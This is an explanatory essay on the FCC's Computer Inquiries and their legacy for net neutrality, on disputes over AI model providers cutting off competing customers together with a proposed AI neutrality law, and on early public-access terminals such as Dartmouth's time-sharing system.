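Strassburg later recalled wanting a regulator to "be out in front" for once, instead of fixing problems afterwards. The FCC announced its inquiry in November 1966. According to History of Computer Communications' *The FCC and Computer Inquiry I 1966-1967*, the FCC asked in its notice when data processing and message switching "are or should be subject to" the Communications Act, the 1934 law under which it regulated telephones. It also asked what computer companies needed from the telephone network and how to protect private information.

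By Werbach's count, more than 60 organizations submitted over 3,000 pages of comments. The FCC's staff could not digest so much technical material, so they hired the Stanford Research Institute to review it. The institute delivered its report in February 1969, but the staff found that too technical as well. Strassburg asked Paul Baran to explain it to them. Baran agreed but soon resigned from the job because AT&T had offered a contract to the research institute he had founded. The Stanford institute had also warned in its report that the information collected was "not complete enough" to support specific and far-reaching decisions.

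In April 1970 the FCC nevertheless reached a tentative decision that data processing was "essentially competitive" and did not need regulation. It cited estimates of more than 800 service bureaus, more than 5,000 companies that sold spare time on their computers, and over 1,000 banks that processed data for customers. It also found that the market was growing quickly and that new companies needed little capital to enter it.

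These figures had the same weakness as Irwin's count of bureaus. The number of time-sharing companies that survived the shakeout is better evidence for the FCC's conclusion than the FCC's own list. Because customers had so many suppliers to choose from, the FCC did not have to settle whether large computers were cheaper per calculation.

The FCC relied on a 1968 Supreme Court decision about cable television to argue that its authority could cover services nobody had imagined in 1934. It chose not to use that authority to regulate computing, but it reserved the right to reconsider if abuses appeared or the industry's structure changed. It left questions about privacy and the quality of telephone lines unresolved, and they largely disappeared from the later inquiries.

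### Maximum separation

Telephone and telegraph companies that wanted to sell computing posed a harder problem. Suppose a telephone company with 500,000 subscribers pays $600,000 a year for a computer and uses half of its capacity to process other firms' data. If it charges the whole cost to the telephone business, each subscriber pays an extra 60 cents a year, which few will notice. The data-processing business gets $300,000 worth of computing for free, while a competitor has to pay for its own. The telephone company could also give that competitor slow repairs or poor lines, or refuse it service over an alleged breach of the tariff.

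In March 1971, by four votes to three, the FCC adopted a form of structural separation that it called "maximum separation". A carrier could sell data processing, but only on these conditions:

- It had to set up a separate company with its own accounts, officers, staff and computers.
- That company had to lease lines at the public tariff, as its competitors did.
- The carrier had to give the FCC copies of its agreements with the company.
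- The carrier could not promote the company's services or sell spare time on its own computers.
- The company could not use the carrier's name, and the carrier could not buy data processing from it.

The rule prevented carriers from using idle machines in the way that had made time-sharing attractive. The FCC refused to let Western Union sell the spare capacity of its backup computers because those machines had to be available at once if the main ones failed. A computer rented for $30,000 a month that stood idle half the time wasted $15,000 a month, which the carrier's ordinary customers would normally have paid for.

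GTE, the largest telephone company outside AT&T's system, challenged the rule along with Western Union and others. In *GTE Service Corp. v. FCC* (1973), a federal appeals court upheld the main requirements, finding that the FCC could insist on a separate company to protect telephone customers from paying for a carrier's other ventures. But the court struck down the bans on using the carrier's name and on buying data processing from the separate company. It reasoned that these bans protected computer companies from competition, and the FCC had just announced it would not regulate their industry.

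The FCC had meant the ban on purchases to block another form of subsidy. A carrier could pay its computer company $1 million for work worth $700,000, and the computer company could use the extra $300,000 to undercut its rivals. After the ruling, the FCC could still refuse to let a carrier recover the excess through telephone rates, but it would first have had to notice the overpayment, which would have been difficult if there was no market price for the work.

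AT&T did not have to set up such a company, because its 1956 decree kept it out of data processing altogether. Samet warned that if a court ever lifted the decree, the 1973 ruling would leave AT&T in a market where the FCC had little control.

### Who decided what counted as computing

Many services, like Telequote IV, combined data processing with messages. The FCC called them hybrid services and classified them by their main purpose. If messages were only incidental to the data processing, the whole service was unregulated. If customers bought the service mainly to communicate, the seller had to become a common carrier.

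If Bunker-Ramo was right that messages made up 2 percent of its traffic, Telequote IV would probably have counted as data processing. But the FCC also planned to ask whether the messaging could work independently of the processing and whether it replaced a carrier's own service. Western Union could still have argued that Telequote replaced its telegrams, since brokers could have used it to send orders.

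The FCC declined to give examples of where the line fell and planned to judge cases as they arose. Western Union and other carriers would have made the first judgment, since a carrier that thought a customer's service was really communications could report the customer to the FCC or refuse to supply lines. Samet pointed out that carriers would be judging services that might compete with their own, and that a small company could have to pay for a hearing before it had earned anything. An unregulated company could also run into trouble again as its business changed.

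The 1971 decision therefore gave Bunker-Ramo's successors a better legal argument but did not remove the practical problem. The FCC said the Communications Act already prohibited favoring an affiliate, and made no special rule against it.

### When terminals became computers

The 1971 rules assumed that a central computer did the processing and a terminal only sent and received text. Cheap memory and microprocessors soon made that assumption outdated. In November 1975 AT&T filed a tariff for the Dataspeed 40/4, a terminal that held up to 72 lines of text and let the user correct them before sending them to a distant computer.

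The memory saved a great deal of connection time. If each line of text has 80 characters, a full message has 5,760. Someone typing it at five characters a second keeps the connection open for about 19 minutes. A terminal that stores the message and sends it all at once at 2,400 bits per second needs about 24 seconds, counting ten bits for each character.

IBM argued that AT&T's terminal was data processing because it did work previously done by the central computer. AT&T replied that teletypewriter users had long corrected messages on paper tape before sending them, and that the terminal only automated this. The head of the FCC's common carrier bureau agreed with IBM, but in December 1976 the commissioners overruled him. They decided that the terminal was part of a communications service, partly because it made better use of the lines.

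At the time, 79 suppliers offered at least 220 comparable terminals. The commissioners disagreed with IBM, so AT&T could sell its terminal as a regulated service while its competitors sold similar machines as ordinary goods. Had they agreed, the 1956 decree would have kept AT&T out of a competitive market. Samet thought the FCC had bent its classification to help AT&T, and would have preferred the agency to judge the terminal by its function, regardless of who sold it.

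The FCC had opened a second inquiry in 1976 to find a better definition. It first proposed that a service was data processing if it changed the "semantic content", or meaning, of a customer's information, and then replaced "semantic" with "information". Samet illustrated the difference with a system that receives an order for ten widgets and changes it to five because the customer already has five. The customer still ends up with ten, so the meaning of the request is arguably the same, but the information has clearly changed.

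The distinction also produced stranger results. A computer that corrected a letter in a word because noise on the line had damaged it was providing communications, but if it corrected the same letter because the customer had misspelled the word, it was processing data. Telephone companies were meanwhile installing exchanges that were powerful computers and could do both.

### Basic and enhanced services

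In its 1980 decision, the FCC stopped trying to define data processing and instead divided services into basic and enhanced. A basic service only carried a customer's information from one place to another. An enhanced service was any service sold over the network that used a computer to do more than this, such as changing the content or format of the information, supplying additional information, or letting the customer use information stored on the system. The FCC kept basic services under common carrier regulation, but not enhanced services.

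The FCC no longer had to work out a service's main purpose, because a service that added computer processing to transmission counted as enhanced. It also stopped treating terminals and other customer equipment as part of the telephone service.

| Service | Under the 1971 rules | Under the 1980 rules |
|---|---|---|
| A leased line between two offices | Communications, regulated | Basic, regulated |
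| Payroll processing on a shared computer | Data processing, unregulated | Enhanced, unregulated |
| Share prices combined with messages between brokers | Depended on the main purpose | Enhanced, unregulated |
| A mailbox that keeps messages until someone collects them | Probably communications, regulated | Enhanced, unregulated |
| A terminal with its own memory | Disputed, as with the Dataspeed | Customer equipment, sold separately |

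The change helped companies that wanted to build new services on the network. It also strengthened their position as customers, because a telephone company that sold enhanced services had to offer competitors the underlying transmission on the same terms. Noam, a business professor at Columbia University, described the decision as the culmination of a fundamental change in federal policy that began in 1968.

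The FCC now allowed AT&T to sell enhanced services and equipment, but only through a separate subsidiary. It dropped the subsidiary requirement for smaller carriers. The 1982 settlement that broke up AT&T also ended the company's 1956 restriction. AT&T's local telephone companies became independent in 1984, and the settlement kept them out of information services for several more years.

### What changed in 1986

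Requiring a separate subsidiary made some useful services awkward to provide. A telephone company that wanted to sell voicemail, for example, might have to run it on a separate computer, even though its exchange already handled the calls. In 1986, in its third inquiry, the FCC decided that AT&T and the local companies could sell enhanced services without a separate subsidiary. In return, they had to give competitors an equivalent connection to the network and account separately for the costs of the two businesses.

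Those accounts were hard to check. Suppose an exchange costs $1 million with voicemail and would have cost $900,000 without it, and voicemail uses 30 percent of its capacity. The company can put the cost of voicemail at $100,000, the extra expense, or a regulator can put it at $300,000, voicemail's share of the machine. Both figures are defensible, but a voicemail company that has to buy its own computer may be able to compete with a price based on $300,000 and not with one based on $100,000. Under structural separation, the FCC had avoided much of this argument by requiring each business to buy its own equipment.

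In 1990, a federal appeals court found the FCC's reasons for giving up separation inadequate, and in 1994 it again found them inadequate in part. The FCC was still revising the rules in 1995, nearly 30 years after its first notice.

### From enhanced services to net neutrality

When Congress rewrote the Communications Act in 1996, it adopted the FCC's categories but renamed basic service "telecommunications" and enhanced service "information service". Brookings' *Governing the AI transition* (2026), an article on the law's thirtieth anniversary, describes the 1996 law as an attempt to let telephone, cable and other companies compete in one another's markets. The FCC implemented the law through more than 100 rulemakings and other actions.

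The categories worked well for dial-up internet access, where a household typically bought a telephone line from one company and internet service from another. The line was telecommunications and the internet service was an information service. But a broadband customer usually bought both from the company that owned the wire, and the FCC had to decide whether the combination was an information service or a telecommunications service with other features added.

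In 2002 the FCC classified cable broadband as an information service, and in 2005 it did the same for broadband over telephone lines. It also stopped applying the Computer Inquiry rules to telephone companies' broadband. A company that wanted to sell internet access over another company's broadband line therefore lost the right to buy transmission on equal terms.

The classification also weakened the FCC's authority to require net neutrality, the principle that internet providers should not unreasonably block or favor traffic. Werbach compares the concern behind net neutrality to Bunker-Ramo's, because in both cases a company depended on a network owner that might want to compete with it. The FCC adopted neutrality rules in 2010, but a court struck down most of them in 2014 because they treated broadband companies as common carriers after the FCC had said they were not. The FCC reclassified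 broadband as telecommunications in 2015, reversed that decision in 2017 and restored it in 2024.

In January 2025 the Sixth Circuit Court of Appeals struck down the 2024 rules. It held that broadband companies offer only an information service, so the FCC could not regulate them as common carriers. Six months earlier, the Supreme Court had told judges to stop deferring to agencies' interpretations of unclear laws, so the Sixth Circuit interpreted the 1996 Act itself. Unless the Supreme Court disagrees, Congress would have to change the law before the FCC could restore the rules.

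Brookings concludes that lawmakers tend to define the future by the technology they already know, and recommends that AI regulation focus on how powerful companies behave instead of specifying the technology. The Computer Inquiries support this only in part. The 1971 definitions lasted less than ten years, but the 1980 line lasted much longer because the FCC had defined a simple activity, carrying information unchanged, and left everything else outside that definition. Renting out processors without touching what the customer runs on them is a fairly close equivalent in AI, but supplying a model is not, because a model's purpose is to produce information that the customer did not send.

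### Did the rules make the personal computer and the internet possible?

Werbach argues that the personal computer and internet markets "developed as a direct result" of the first inquiry. The argument draws on law professor Steve Bickerstaff's 1999 article *Shackles on the Giant*. Because the FCC left data processing unregulated, AT&T's decree kept the company out of that business. Smaller companies then built data networks that did not depend on one telephone company's large computers and simple terminals, and personal computers later fitted easily into those networks. Bickerstaff thought AT&T would otherwise have tried hard to "curtail, delay, or defeat" the personal computer, partly by offering software and services over its own network.

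AT&T's response to competition elsewhere makes this believable. When new companies such as Microwave Communications, Inc. (MCI) began offering long-distance private lines, AT&T cut its own prices sharply on busy routes. In 1973 its chairman, John deButts, called for "a moratorium on further experiments in economics". History of Computer Communications' *Antitrust, Computer Inquiry II and the Break-up of AT&T* describes him as determined from the outset to end the company's tolerance of such changes.

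But AT&T could have fought the personal computer, but not stopped it. Microprocessors were making computing cheap whatever the FCC decided, and someone using a spreadsheet at a desk did not need a telephone line. Samet observed in 1978 that customers were already doing more of their processing locally because computing was getting cheaper relative to communications. Time-sharing companies had good reason to defend central computers, and no decree restricted them, yet they lost their customers to minicomputers and personal computers. AT&T had far more money and might have held out longer by subsidizing its terminals.

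Experience abroad does not settle whether personal computers would have succeeded in the United States without the FCC's rules. French households were slow to buy computers, but Minitel's free terminals were only one possible reason. In Britain, the Post Office was free to sell both computing and telephone lines, and cheap home computers such as Sinclair's still sold in very large numbers in the early 1980s. This is only modest evidence that they would have succeeded in the United States, because the Post Office was a much weaker computer company than AT&T would have been.

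Regulation may have encouraged local computing by accident. The Justice Department suggested in the second inquiry that companies were distributing their processing partly to avoid the expense of regulated communications. If so, expensive telephone lines were partly responsible for the effect that Werbach attributes to the exclusion of AT&T.

The case is stronger for the internet, because an internet company could not avoid the telephone network. But rules about access to the network probably mattered more here than the 1971 separation rule. After the Carterfone decision, AT&T still made customers rent a protective unit for another company's modem. Two studies for the FCC in 1970 found that manufacturers could meet safety standards without the unit. The FCC then moved toward certifying equipment, and in 1977 the courts upheld its program. After that, a household could directly connect a certified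 modem, which could dial and answer by itself.

The inquiry also helped bring competition to the lines themselves. Manley Irwin, who had helped design the inquiry, persuaded Strassburg that online services would need suppliers like MCI, because AT&T alone could not meet all their needs. The FCC approved MCI's first route by one vote in 1969. Within two years, 31 companies had applied to build a total of 40,000 miles of microwave links, according to *The Unraveling, Part 2*.

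The category of enhanced services later made dial-up internet cheaper, because the FCC exempted these services from the per-minute charges that long-distance companies paid to local telephone companies. At, say, 3 cents a minute, a customer who spent 20 hours a month online would have cost an internet provider $36 in charges. Many American providers in the late 1990s sold unlimited access for about $20 a month, which they could not have done at that rate.

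The Defense Department paid for ARPANET, the network that led to the internet, and the National Science Foundation funded a successor. None of these rules created the internet's technology, and the 1971 rules could even have been an obstacle. History of Computer Communications notes that, under them, anyone who sold a service like ARPANET to the public would have had to become a common carrier.

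## Must a model provider serve its competitors?

Many software companies buy access to a model from a developer that also sells a product like theirs, much as Bunker-Ramo relied on Western Union for telephone lines. Cursor, a popular tool for writing software with AI, ran largely on Anthropic's models when Anthropic launched its own coding tool, Claude Code, in February 2025. A year later those two products and Microsoft's GitHub Copilot had roughly equal shares of the market, according to Brookings' *What happens when AI companies compete with their customers?* (2026). By then Anthropic had also released tools for legal and financial work, fields where other companies were already building products on its models.

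If competing models are nearly interchangeable, selling access to them earns little, and developers need income from finished products to pay for chips and data centers. Customers may get better products this way, because a developer knows its own model well. But the developer also decides what its competitors pay for access, how quickly it answers their requests and whether they get its newest model. Investments can create the same conflict of interest. *AI Neutrality* (Ramzanali and Rajan, 2026) points out that OpenAI's start-up fund has invested in Harvey, which makes legal software. OpenAI therefore has a reason to favor Harvey over other legal start-ups that use its models.

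Anthropic's commercial terms forbid customers from using its models "to build a competing product or service" without its approval. The Google and OpenAI terms that Brookings quotes are narrower and forbid only developing competing models. A company that builds a coding tool on Claude could therefore breach Anthropic's terms simply because Claude Code exists, although Anthropic has let many such companies operate.

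### Windsurf and Cursor

Windsurf sold a coding tool that ran by default on its own adapted version of Claude. In April 2025 its revenue was running at $100 million a year, and OpenAI was in talks to buy it for $3 billion. The press reported in early May that the two companies had reached a deal. Less than a month later, before either had announced a purchase, Anthropic told Windsurf that it would cut off the company's direct access to Claude models within five days.

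Windsurf's chief executive, Varun Mohan, objected to the short notice and wrote that "we wanted to pay them for the full capacity", The American Bazaar reported. Windsurf could still get some capacity from other companies that hosted Claude, but not enough for all its users, and some left for competing tools.

An Anthropic spokesperson said the company was "prioritizing capacity for sustainable partnerships". Jared Kaplan, its co-founder and chief science officer, said at a TechCrunch conference on 5 June that it would be "odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI". *Anthropic co-founder on cutting access to Windsurf* (Zeff, 2025) reported that Anthropic cut Windsurf's access mainly because OpenAI was expected to buy Windsurf. Kaplan also mentioned limited computing capacity, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news* (2025).

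OpenAI never completed the purchase. In July Google paid $2.4 billion in a deal to hire Windsurf's chief executive and other leaders, and Cognition, which makes a competing coding agent, bought the rest of the company.

Ramzanali and Rajan stress that Anthropic also had Claude Code to protect, but Kaplan's explanation fits the later events better. Anthropic went on supplying Cursor, a larger competitor to Claude Code, and by November 2025 Windsurf's default model was based on Claude, even though Windsurf's owner had a competing product of its own. But Anthropic had cut off Windsurf while it was still independent, because of reports about who might buy it. Other start-ups could reasonably conclude that an offer from one developer might lead another to cut off their access to its model, which would also make them less valuable to the buyer.

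Anthropic has also acted more directly against rival developers. In August 2025 it ended OpenAI's own access to Claude, saying OpenAI had used Claude to test GPT-5 before release. In January 2026 it blocked xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which had been using Claude through Cursor.

OpenAI made a similar decision about Cursor in August 2026, after SpaceX, xAI's owner, bought Cursor for $60 billion. In *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX*, OpenAI proposed to stop supplying Cursor with its models on 12 November, 76 days later, and said it would not provide future models in the meantime. It doubted that SpaceX would keep to its terms, because Twitter, now part of SpaceX, had broken a contract and Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms of service.

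This reason is stronger than Anthropic's was, since SpaceX had bought Cursor and one of SpaceX's companies had admittedly broken the rules. But SpaceX is also a competitor, and outsiders cannot tell how much each consideration counted. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition* that European rules on switching cloud suppliers protect customers who want to leave but not customers their supplier drops. Cursor at least had a substitute in Grok 4.5, which it had released with SpaceX's AI business in July.

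### The AI neutrality proposal

In January 2026, Asad Ramzanali, director of AI and technology policy at the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, and Akhil Rajan, a law and doctoral student at Yale, proposed a nondiscrimination rule for companies that sell access to models, with sample language for Congress. The rule would outlaw "any unjust or unreasonable discrimination" between similarly situated customers, wording they adapted from the Communications Act of 1934. It would cover prices, speed, reliability, request limits and the versions of a model that each customer can get.

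The sample law would also stop a provider from:

- putting its own businesses, partners or investments first when computing capacity is short
- bundling model access with a product that the customer does not need in order to use the model
- charging customers for switching to another model or for using several at once
- using confidential business information from a customer's app to compete with that app

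A provider would have to publish its prices and its policies on quality and on refusing service. It could still sell faster service at a higher price, as long as it did not use these tiers to discriminate.

The rule applies to companies of any size, so a two-person firm that sold access to a small model would have the same duties as Google. The definition of a foundation model is also so broad that it could include a spam filter, because it covers components that use AI and statistical or machine-learning methods to turn inputs into outputs. Congress would need to narrow the definition to avoid regulating thousands of ordinary software companies.

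Providers would not have to serve companies that a foreign adversary controls or that appear on certain US sanctions and security lists, and they could obey court orders and other laws. Ramzanali and Rajan also meant to let providers act against fraud and security threats, but the sample clause has a drafting error. It says that nothing in the law requires a provider to protect against fraud, when it should say that nothing prevents one from doing so.

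### The telegraph and the Carterfone

Ramzanali took the proposal to a Senate subcommittee in July 2026. *Testimony of Asad Ramzanali* (Ramzanali, 2026) traced equal treatment to the company Samuel Morse formed in 1846 to sell telegraph service. The company promised in its charter documents that "the first to come shall be first served", with exceptions such as government messages in great emergencies. New York put the principle into law in 1848, and in 1860 Congress made it a condition of its subsidy for a transcontinental line. Connecticut extended its telegraph law to telephones in 1879, three years after Bell's invention, by inserting the words "or telephone".

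These examples are good evidence that legislators sometimes required equal treatment before there was a long record of abuse. They are less useful for writing a rule today. Telegraph clerks could see which message had arrived first, and most messages took a similar amount of work. A request to a model may take a second or several hours, so serving requests strictly in order could leave thousands of people waiting behind one long job. A rule for AI therefore has to use a vaguer standard, such as equal treatment for "similarly situated" customers.

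AT&T supplied both telephone service and the equipment used with it, so the Carterfone ruling of 1968 involved competing products. The FCC held that AT&T could not ban an outside device like the Carterfone unless it harmed the telephone system. Ramzanali credits the decision with creating the conditions for answering machines, fax machines and modems, although AT&T's protective unit held back independent modems for several years.

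Buyers of the Carterfone already paid for telephone service and wanted to connect the device to it. The closest equivalent in AI is a person who pays for a Claude subscription and wants to use it through another company's software. VentureBeat reported in January 2026 that Anthropic was cracking down on unauthorized use of this kind. The comparison supports allowing such use, except that outside software can run a model all day and cost the developer more than the subscriber's fixed monthly fee.

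Windsurf, by contrast, was buying model access and reselling it as part of its own product. AT&T's tariffs still restricted the resale of telephone lines after the Carterfone decision, and the FCC did not order AT&T to allow resale until 1976. The 1976 decision is probably a better precedent for Windsurf than Carterfone.

### Four requests

Suppose a company with a competing coding tool offers to pay the published price and follow the same rules as other customers. The proposal would forbid the provider from refusing the company, slowing its service or giving it an older model because the two compete. Ramzanali and Rajan say that Anthropic could not have curtailed Windsurf's access under their rule. Anthropic might have argued that a company about to join OpenAI was not "similarly situated" to an independent one, a term the sample law does not define. A court would probably reject that argument,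 because a rule that let providers treat competitors differently would protect almost nobody who needed it.

The provider could refuse a customer it suspected of fraud, at least once Congress had corrected the faulty clause. Even without the correction, a suspected fraudster is not in the same position as an honest buyer. It is hard to say how much suspicion is enough. A fast-growing rival may send large bursts of automated requests that resemble abuse, and a provider could use this as an excuse to refuse service. A regulator could check whether the provider had suspended other accounts for the same pattern of use, including those of companies the provider had invested in. The provider would have to publish its policy on refusals, but the sample law does not require it to give the customer reasons or a chance to appeal.

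The sample law does not mention buyers who want to use a model to train a competing one, although all three leading developers restrict this use. Anthropic accused Chinese laboratories of collecting 16 million exchanges. At an illustrative 5 cents each, these would have cost $800,000, a tiny fraction of what it costs to train a frontier model. A developer that had to sell to such buyers at its ordinary price would have less reason to pay for the next model. A court could accept that as a reasonable ground for refusal, and the exception for foreign adversaries might cover some Chinese laboratories. But a US developer such as xAI would have a plausible case for access.

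Congress could settle the question by allowing providers to refuse to serve competitors. It would have to word the permission narrowly, because successful coding companies increasingly train models themselves. Windsurf had adapted Claude, and Cursor helped release Grok 4.5. If a provider could drop any company that trained a model competing with any of its own, it could drop most of the companies the neutrality rule is supposed to protect. A better exception would cover only the use of a provider's answers as training data.

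Under the proposal, a provider could limit or delay ordinary users during a capacity shortage, but not in a way that favored its own businesses or investments. Suppose the provider's own app needs 40 units of computing and outside customers need 60, but only 80 are available. The provider could cut everyone's share by 20 percent, but it could not serve its own app in full and cut outside customers by a third. People who use the provider's own chatbot would sometimes wait longer so that a competitor's users could have their share.

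Such favoritism has already occurred with chips. Ramzanali and Rajan cite a Federal Trade Commission (FTC) finding that a large cloud company gave a start-up lower priority in order to serve a model developer that was its partner. Anthropic could have addressed its concern about capacity by offering guaranteed capacity to any customer willing to sign a long contract, without singling out Windsurf.

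### Separating models from applications

A nondiscrimination rule works best when a regulator can compare two customers. It is harder to apply to a provider's own product, because the provider may not charge itself for model access. Suppose a company that sells a coding tool buys $12 of model access per subscriber each month and has $5 of other costs, so it must charge at least $17 to break even. If the model's developer spends only $6 to provide the same access and has the same $5 of other costs, it can sell its own tool for $15 and still make $4 per subscriber, without denying or slowing anyone's access.

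Structural separation would make this visible. The developer would have to put its applications in a separate company, which would pay the same $12 and, at a price of $15, would lose $2 on every subscriber. The parent might still accept that loss, because its model business would earn $6 from the same subscriber. Separation would therefore need a rule against such subsidies and a way to detect them. The FCC struggled with the same problem under maximum separation.

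Brookings rejects a stricter measure, a ban on model developers selling applications, because developers have skills that benefit customers, especially in coding. This argument also weighs somewhat against requiring developers to sell applications through separate companies. Developers can improve a model by studying how it fails inside a coding tool, and a rule that kept the model and tool teams apart would slow this work. The rule would do less harm if outside toolmakers could report failures on the same terms as the developer's own staff.

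The boundary between model service and application would probably blur faster than the FCC's did. Coding tools once had to break a job into steps, choose files, run tests and send the results back to the model. Newer models can do much of that themselves when a customer gives them access to a computer. OpenAI also sells Frontier, a platform for building and supervising programs that do office work. A regulator could call Frontier an application because employees use it directly, or part of the model service because other companies build on it.

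In 1980 the FCC based its workable line on a simple function, carrying information unchanged, but models have no function that simple. A more practical line for models would depend on what the developer sells. If its own app uses a model or feature that it also offers through the API, outside customers should get it at the same time and on the same terms. This duty would resemble the FCC's 1986 requirement to provide equivalent connections. But a developer could avoid it by keeping its best model out of the API, so Congress would also have to decide whether to allow that.

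### Would the rule be worth having?

The best objection to a duty to serve competitors is that customers have other suppliers. In March 2026 Brookings judged the latest Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models about equally capable at coding, and considered cheap Chinese open-weight models a way around any refusal to supply. Windsurf lost users when Anthropic cut off its access, but it could offer other models and still found a buyer.

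Supporters reply that three companies supply nearly 90 percent of the business market, and that all three are moving into similar applications. Ramzanali and Rajan add that even a temporary lead can matter, because a start-up without the best model for a few months may lose customers for good. In Brookings' *From open internet to open intelligence*, former FCC chairman Tom Wheeler cites research showing that closed models account for about 80 percent of usage and 96 percent of revenue, although open ones are often cheaper. Wheeler blames lock-in, but some customers may find the closed models worth the extra money.

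Alternatives help a company much less if it has only five days to adopt them. It may have to rewrite its instructions for the new model, test that model on its customers' work, and buy capacity when everyone else wants it too. A law requiring, say, 90 days' notice, except in cases of fraud or an urgent security threat, would have solved much of Windsurf's problem and would be far easier to enforce than a general neutrality rule. It would not help a company with no comparable model to switch to.

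Providers also need discretion over security. OpenAI said that more capable models gave it "a new level of accountability" for how partners used Astra, its next model, and a provider may have to stop a dangerous use before it has proof. A neutrality law could let it suspend service immediately and justify the decision to a regulator afterward. The Civitas Institute warns that heavy regulation and vague liability standards can discourage developers from adopting safer designs. That concern is serious for rules on training and testing models, but a duty to treat customers alike leaves those choices to the developer. The vague term "unreasonable" could still make providers slow to drop suspicious customers, which is another reason for a clear security exception.

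Enforcement would be difficult mainly where the provider's own products are involved. Suppose a provider secretly gives one API customer a weaker model, which completes 67 percent of tasks instead of 70 percent. By a standard statistical calculation, an investigator would need to run about 3,800 test tasks through that customer's account, and as many through another customer's, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. At $1 a task, the test would cost less than $8,000. Comparing an API customer with the provider's own app is much harder, because the app adds its own instructions and tools, which could improve its results even if the model were the same.

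Existing law offers customers little help. Brookings explains that under Supreme Court precedent, even a monopolist's refusal to deal with a competitor is not necessarily illegal. Ramzanali and Rajan think the FTC could try to write a neutrality rule under its current powers. They expect companies to challenge such a rule in court, however, and prefer a new statute.

### Where legislation stands

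In July 2026, Ramzanali was still asking Congress to consider the rule. The bill closest to it is the American Innovation and Choice Online Act, which Senators Chuck Grassley and Amy Klobuchar reintroduced in June. According to Roll Call's *Online competition measure again draws industry opposition* (2026), the bill would stop very large platforms from favoring their own products or applying their terms in a discriminatory way when this materially harms competition. The FTC, the Justice Department and state attorneys general would enforce it.

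The bill would apply only to companies with average annual revenue of at least $175 billion and a very large US audience. That could include Google, but Brookings put OpenAI's annual revenue at around $20 billion in early 2026, far below the threshold, and the bill would not have applied to Anthropic when it cut off Windsurf. Committees in both chambers approved earlier versions in 2021 and 2022, but neither became law. More than 30 groups oppose the new bill, partly because it does not require proof that a platform has market power.

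Other AI legislation was also moving slowly. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in mid-September that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. States could act first. California passed its own net neutrality law in 2018, and a federal appeals court allowed the state to enforce it. But *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that Senate negotiators were working on an AI safety bill that would override state AI laws. Depending on its wording, the bill could block a state neutrality rule without creating a federal one.

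The European Union's Digital Markets Act already forbids some large platforms from favoring their own services. In *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners*, Ramzanali and Wheeler (2026) consider that law a natural model for AI, but report that the European Commission decided not to extend it to generative AI services.

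## How public-access terminals worked and whom they reached

Rules on fair access mainly protect people who can already connect. In the 1960s hardly anyone outside a large organization could, and a few projects tried to change that with public-access terminals. These were keyboards with a printer or screen, connected to a shared computer and open to people who did not own one. Dartmouth College in New Hampshire opened its system to students in 1964 and soon let schools connect. Minnesota's school districts built a network in 1967, and in 1973 the state set up the Minnesota Educational Computing Consortium (MECC) to extend computing to the whole state. Also in 1973, activists put a terminal in a Berkeley record store and called their system Community Memory. Anyone could walk in and use Community Memory, while the Dartmouth and Minnesota systems mostly served students and their teachers.

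### A session at the terminal

Suppose that a student at a New England high school in 1968 wants a table of square numbers. The school's terminal is a Teletype, a noisy electric typewriter that prints on a roll of paper. The student dials Dartmouth's computer, hears a steady tone and presses the telephone handset into the two rubber cups of an acoustic coupler, which serves as the modem. (Some terminals had one built in instead.) The student types HELLO, gives a user number, and enters a program in BASIC, a language that the Dartmouth mathematicians John Kemeny and Thomas Kurtz designed for beginners:

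```
10 FOR N = 1 TO 10
20 PRIMT N, N*N
30 NEXT N
40 END
```

The student then types RUN. Line 20 contains a typing mistake, so the computer prints an error message. The student retypes that line with the word PRINT, types RUN again, and gets ten lines of numbers. The rest of the program does not need retyping because it stays on the computer's disk as long as the user sits at the terminal (Kemeny, *The Computer at Dartmouth*, 1966). The student can save the program for another day, or call up a finished one from a shared library.

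The printer was often the slowest part of the system. An ordinary Teletype worked at 110 bits per second, according to *DTSS* (1972), a description by Kiewit Computation Center, which ran Dartmouth's computers. At 11 bits per character, a 1,000-character listing took 100 seconds to print, while most programs needed less than five seconds of computing. Kemeny estimated that an experienced user could still complete a dozen runs in a quarter of an hour.

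### Dartmouth and its schools

In 1958 Kurtz had to take a train to Boston to use a computer. He carried a steel box of punched cards to MIT in the morning and collected the printouts in the late afternoon. If they showed an error, he had to wait two weeks to try again. A few years later he proposed to Kemeny that every Dartmouth student have free access to a computer through time-sharing. The historian Joy Lisi Rankin tells this story in *Back to BASIC*, a Dartmouth Alumni Magazine article adapted from the book *A People's History of Computing in the United States* (2018).

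The college owned the system and did not charge students to use it. Dartmouth Alumni Magazine's *New Computer Network Open to Entire College* put the installation's cost at $800,000. The National Science Foundation contributed more than $500,000, according to *Kiewit*, Kershner's 1972 history of the college's computer center. Students also kept the cost down. Kemeny credited them with writing 90 percent of the system's instructions, work that earned a student assistant about $500 a year plus summer pay. Kershner reports an estimate that a commercial company would have spent $2 million to $3 million on the same work.

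By July 1972 about 1,000 people used the system each day. Together they spent 1,000 hours at terminals over 3,000 sessions but used only eight hours of processor time, so an average session lasted 20 minutes and used less than ten seconds of it. The Kiewit Computation Center estimated that a large new machine for this kind of service would rent for about $50,000 a month. With 25 such days a month, that comes to $2 for each hour at a terminal, not including staff, terminals and telephone lines. General Electric was charging businesses $14 an hour in the mid-1960s.

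Kershner counted 2,600 of the 3,250 undergraduates in 1971 as frequent users. Some of this use was compulsory, because about 80 percent of each freshman class took a year of mathematics, which required them to write four working programs. A study in the spring of 1970 recorded 871 upperclassmen on the system. If that means juniors and seniors, only about half of them were using it after the required course. That was still a very high share for a liberal arts college in 1970. According to Dartmouth Alumni Magazine's *College Computing*, students without research grants were "at the bottom of the priority list" for computer time at most universities.

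Schools could join without paying Dartmouth for computing, but they had to rent a teletype and pay the telephone bill. In 1967 the National Science Foundation gave $142,500 to connect more of them. Students on the network wrote programs that composed haiku, prepared tax returns and scored sailboat races. In Hanover, where the college is, a 13-year-old named Julia Hawthorne wrote a checkers game, and the school computer club ran the scoring for a debate tournament with 150 teams. Any student at a connected school could read and update shared files, so students passed news and games between schools.

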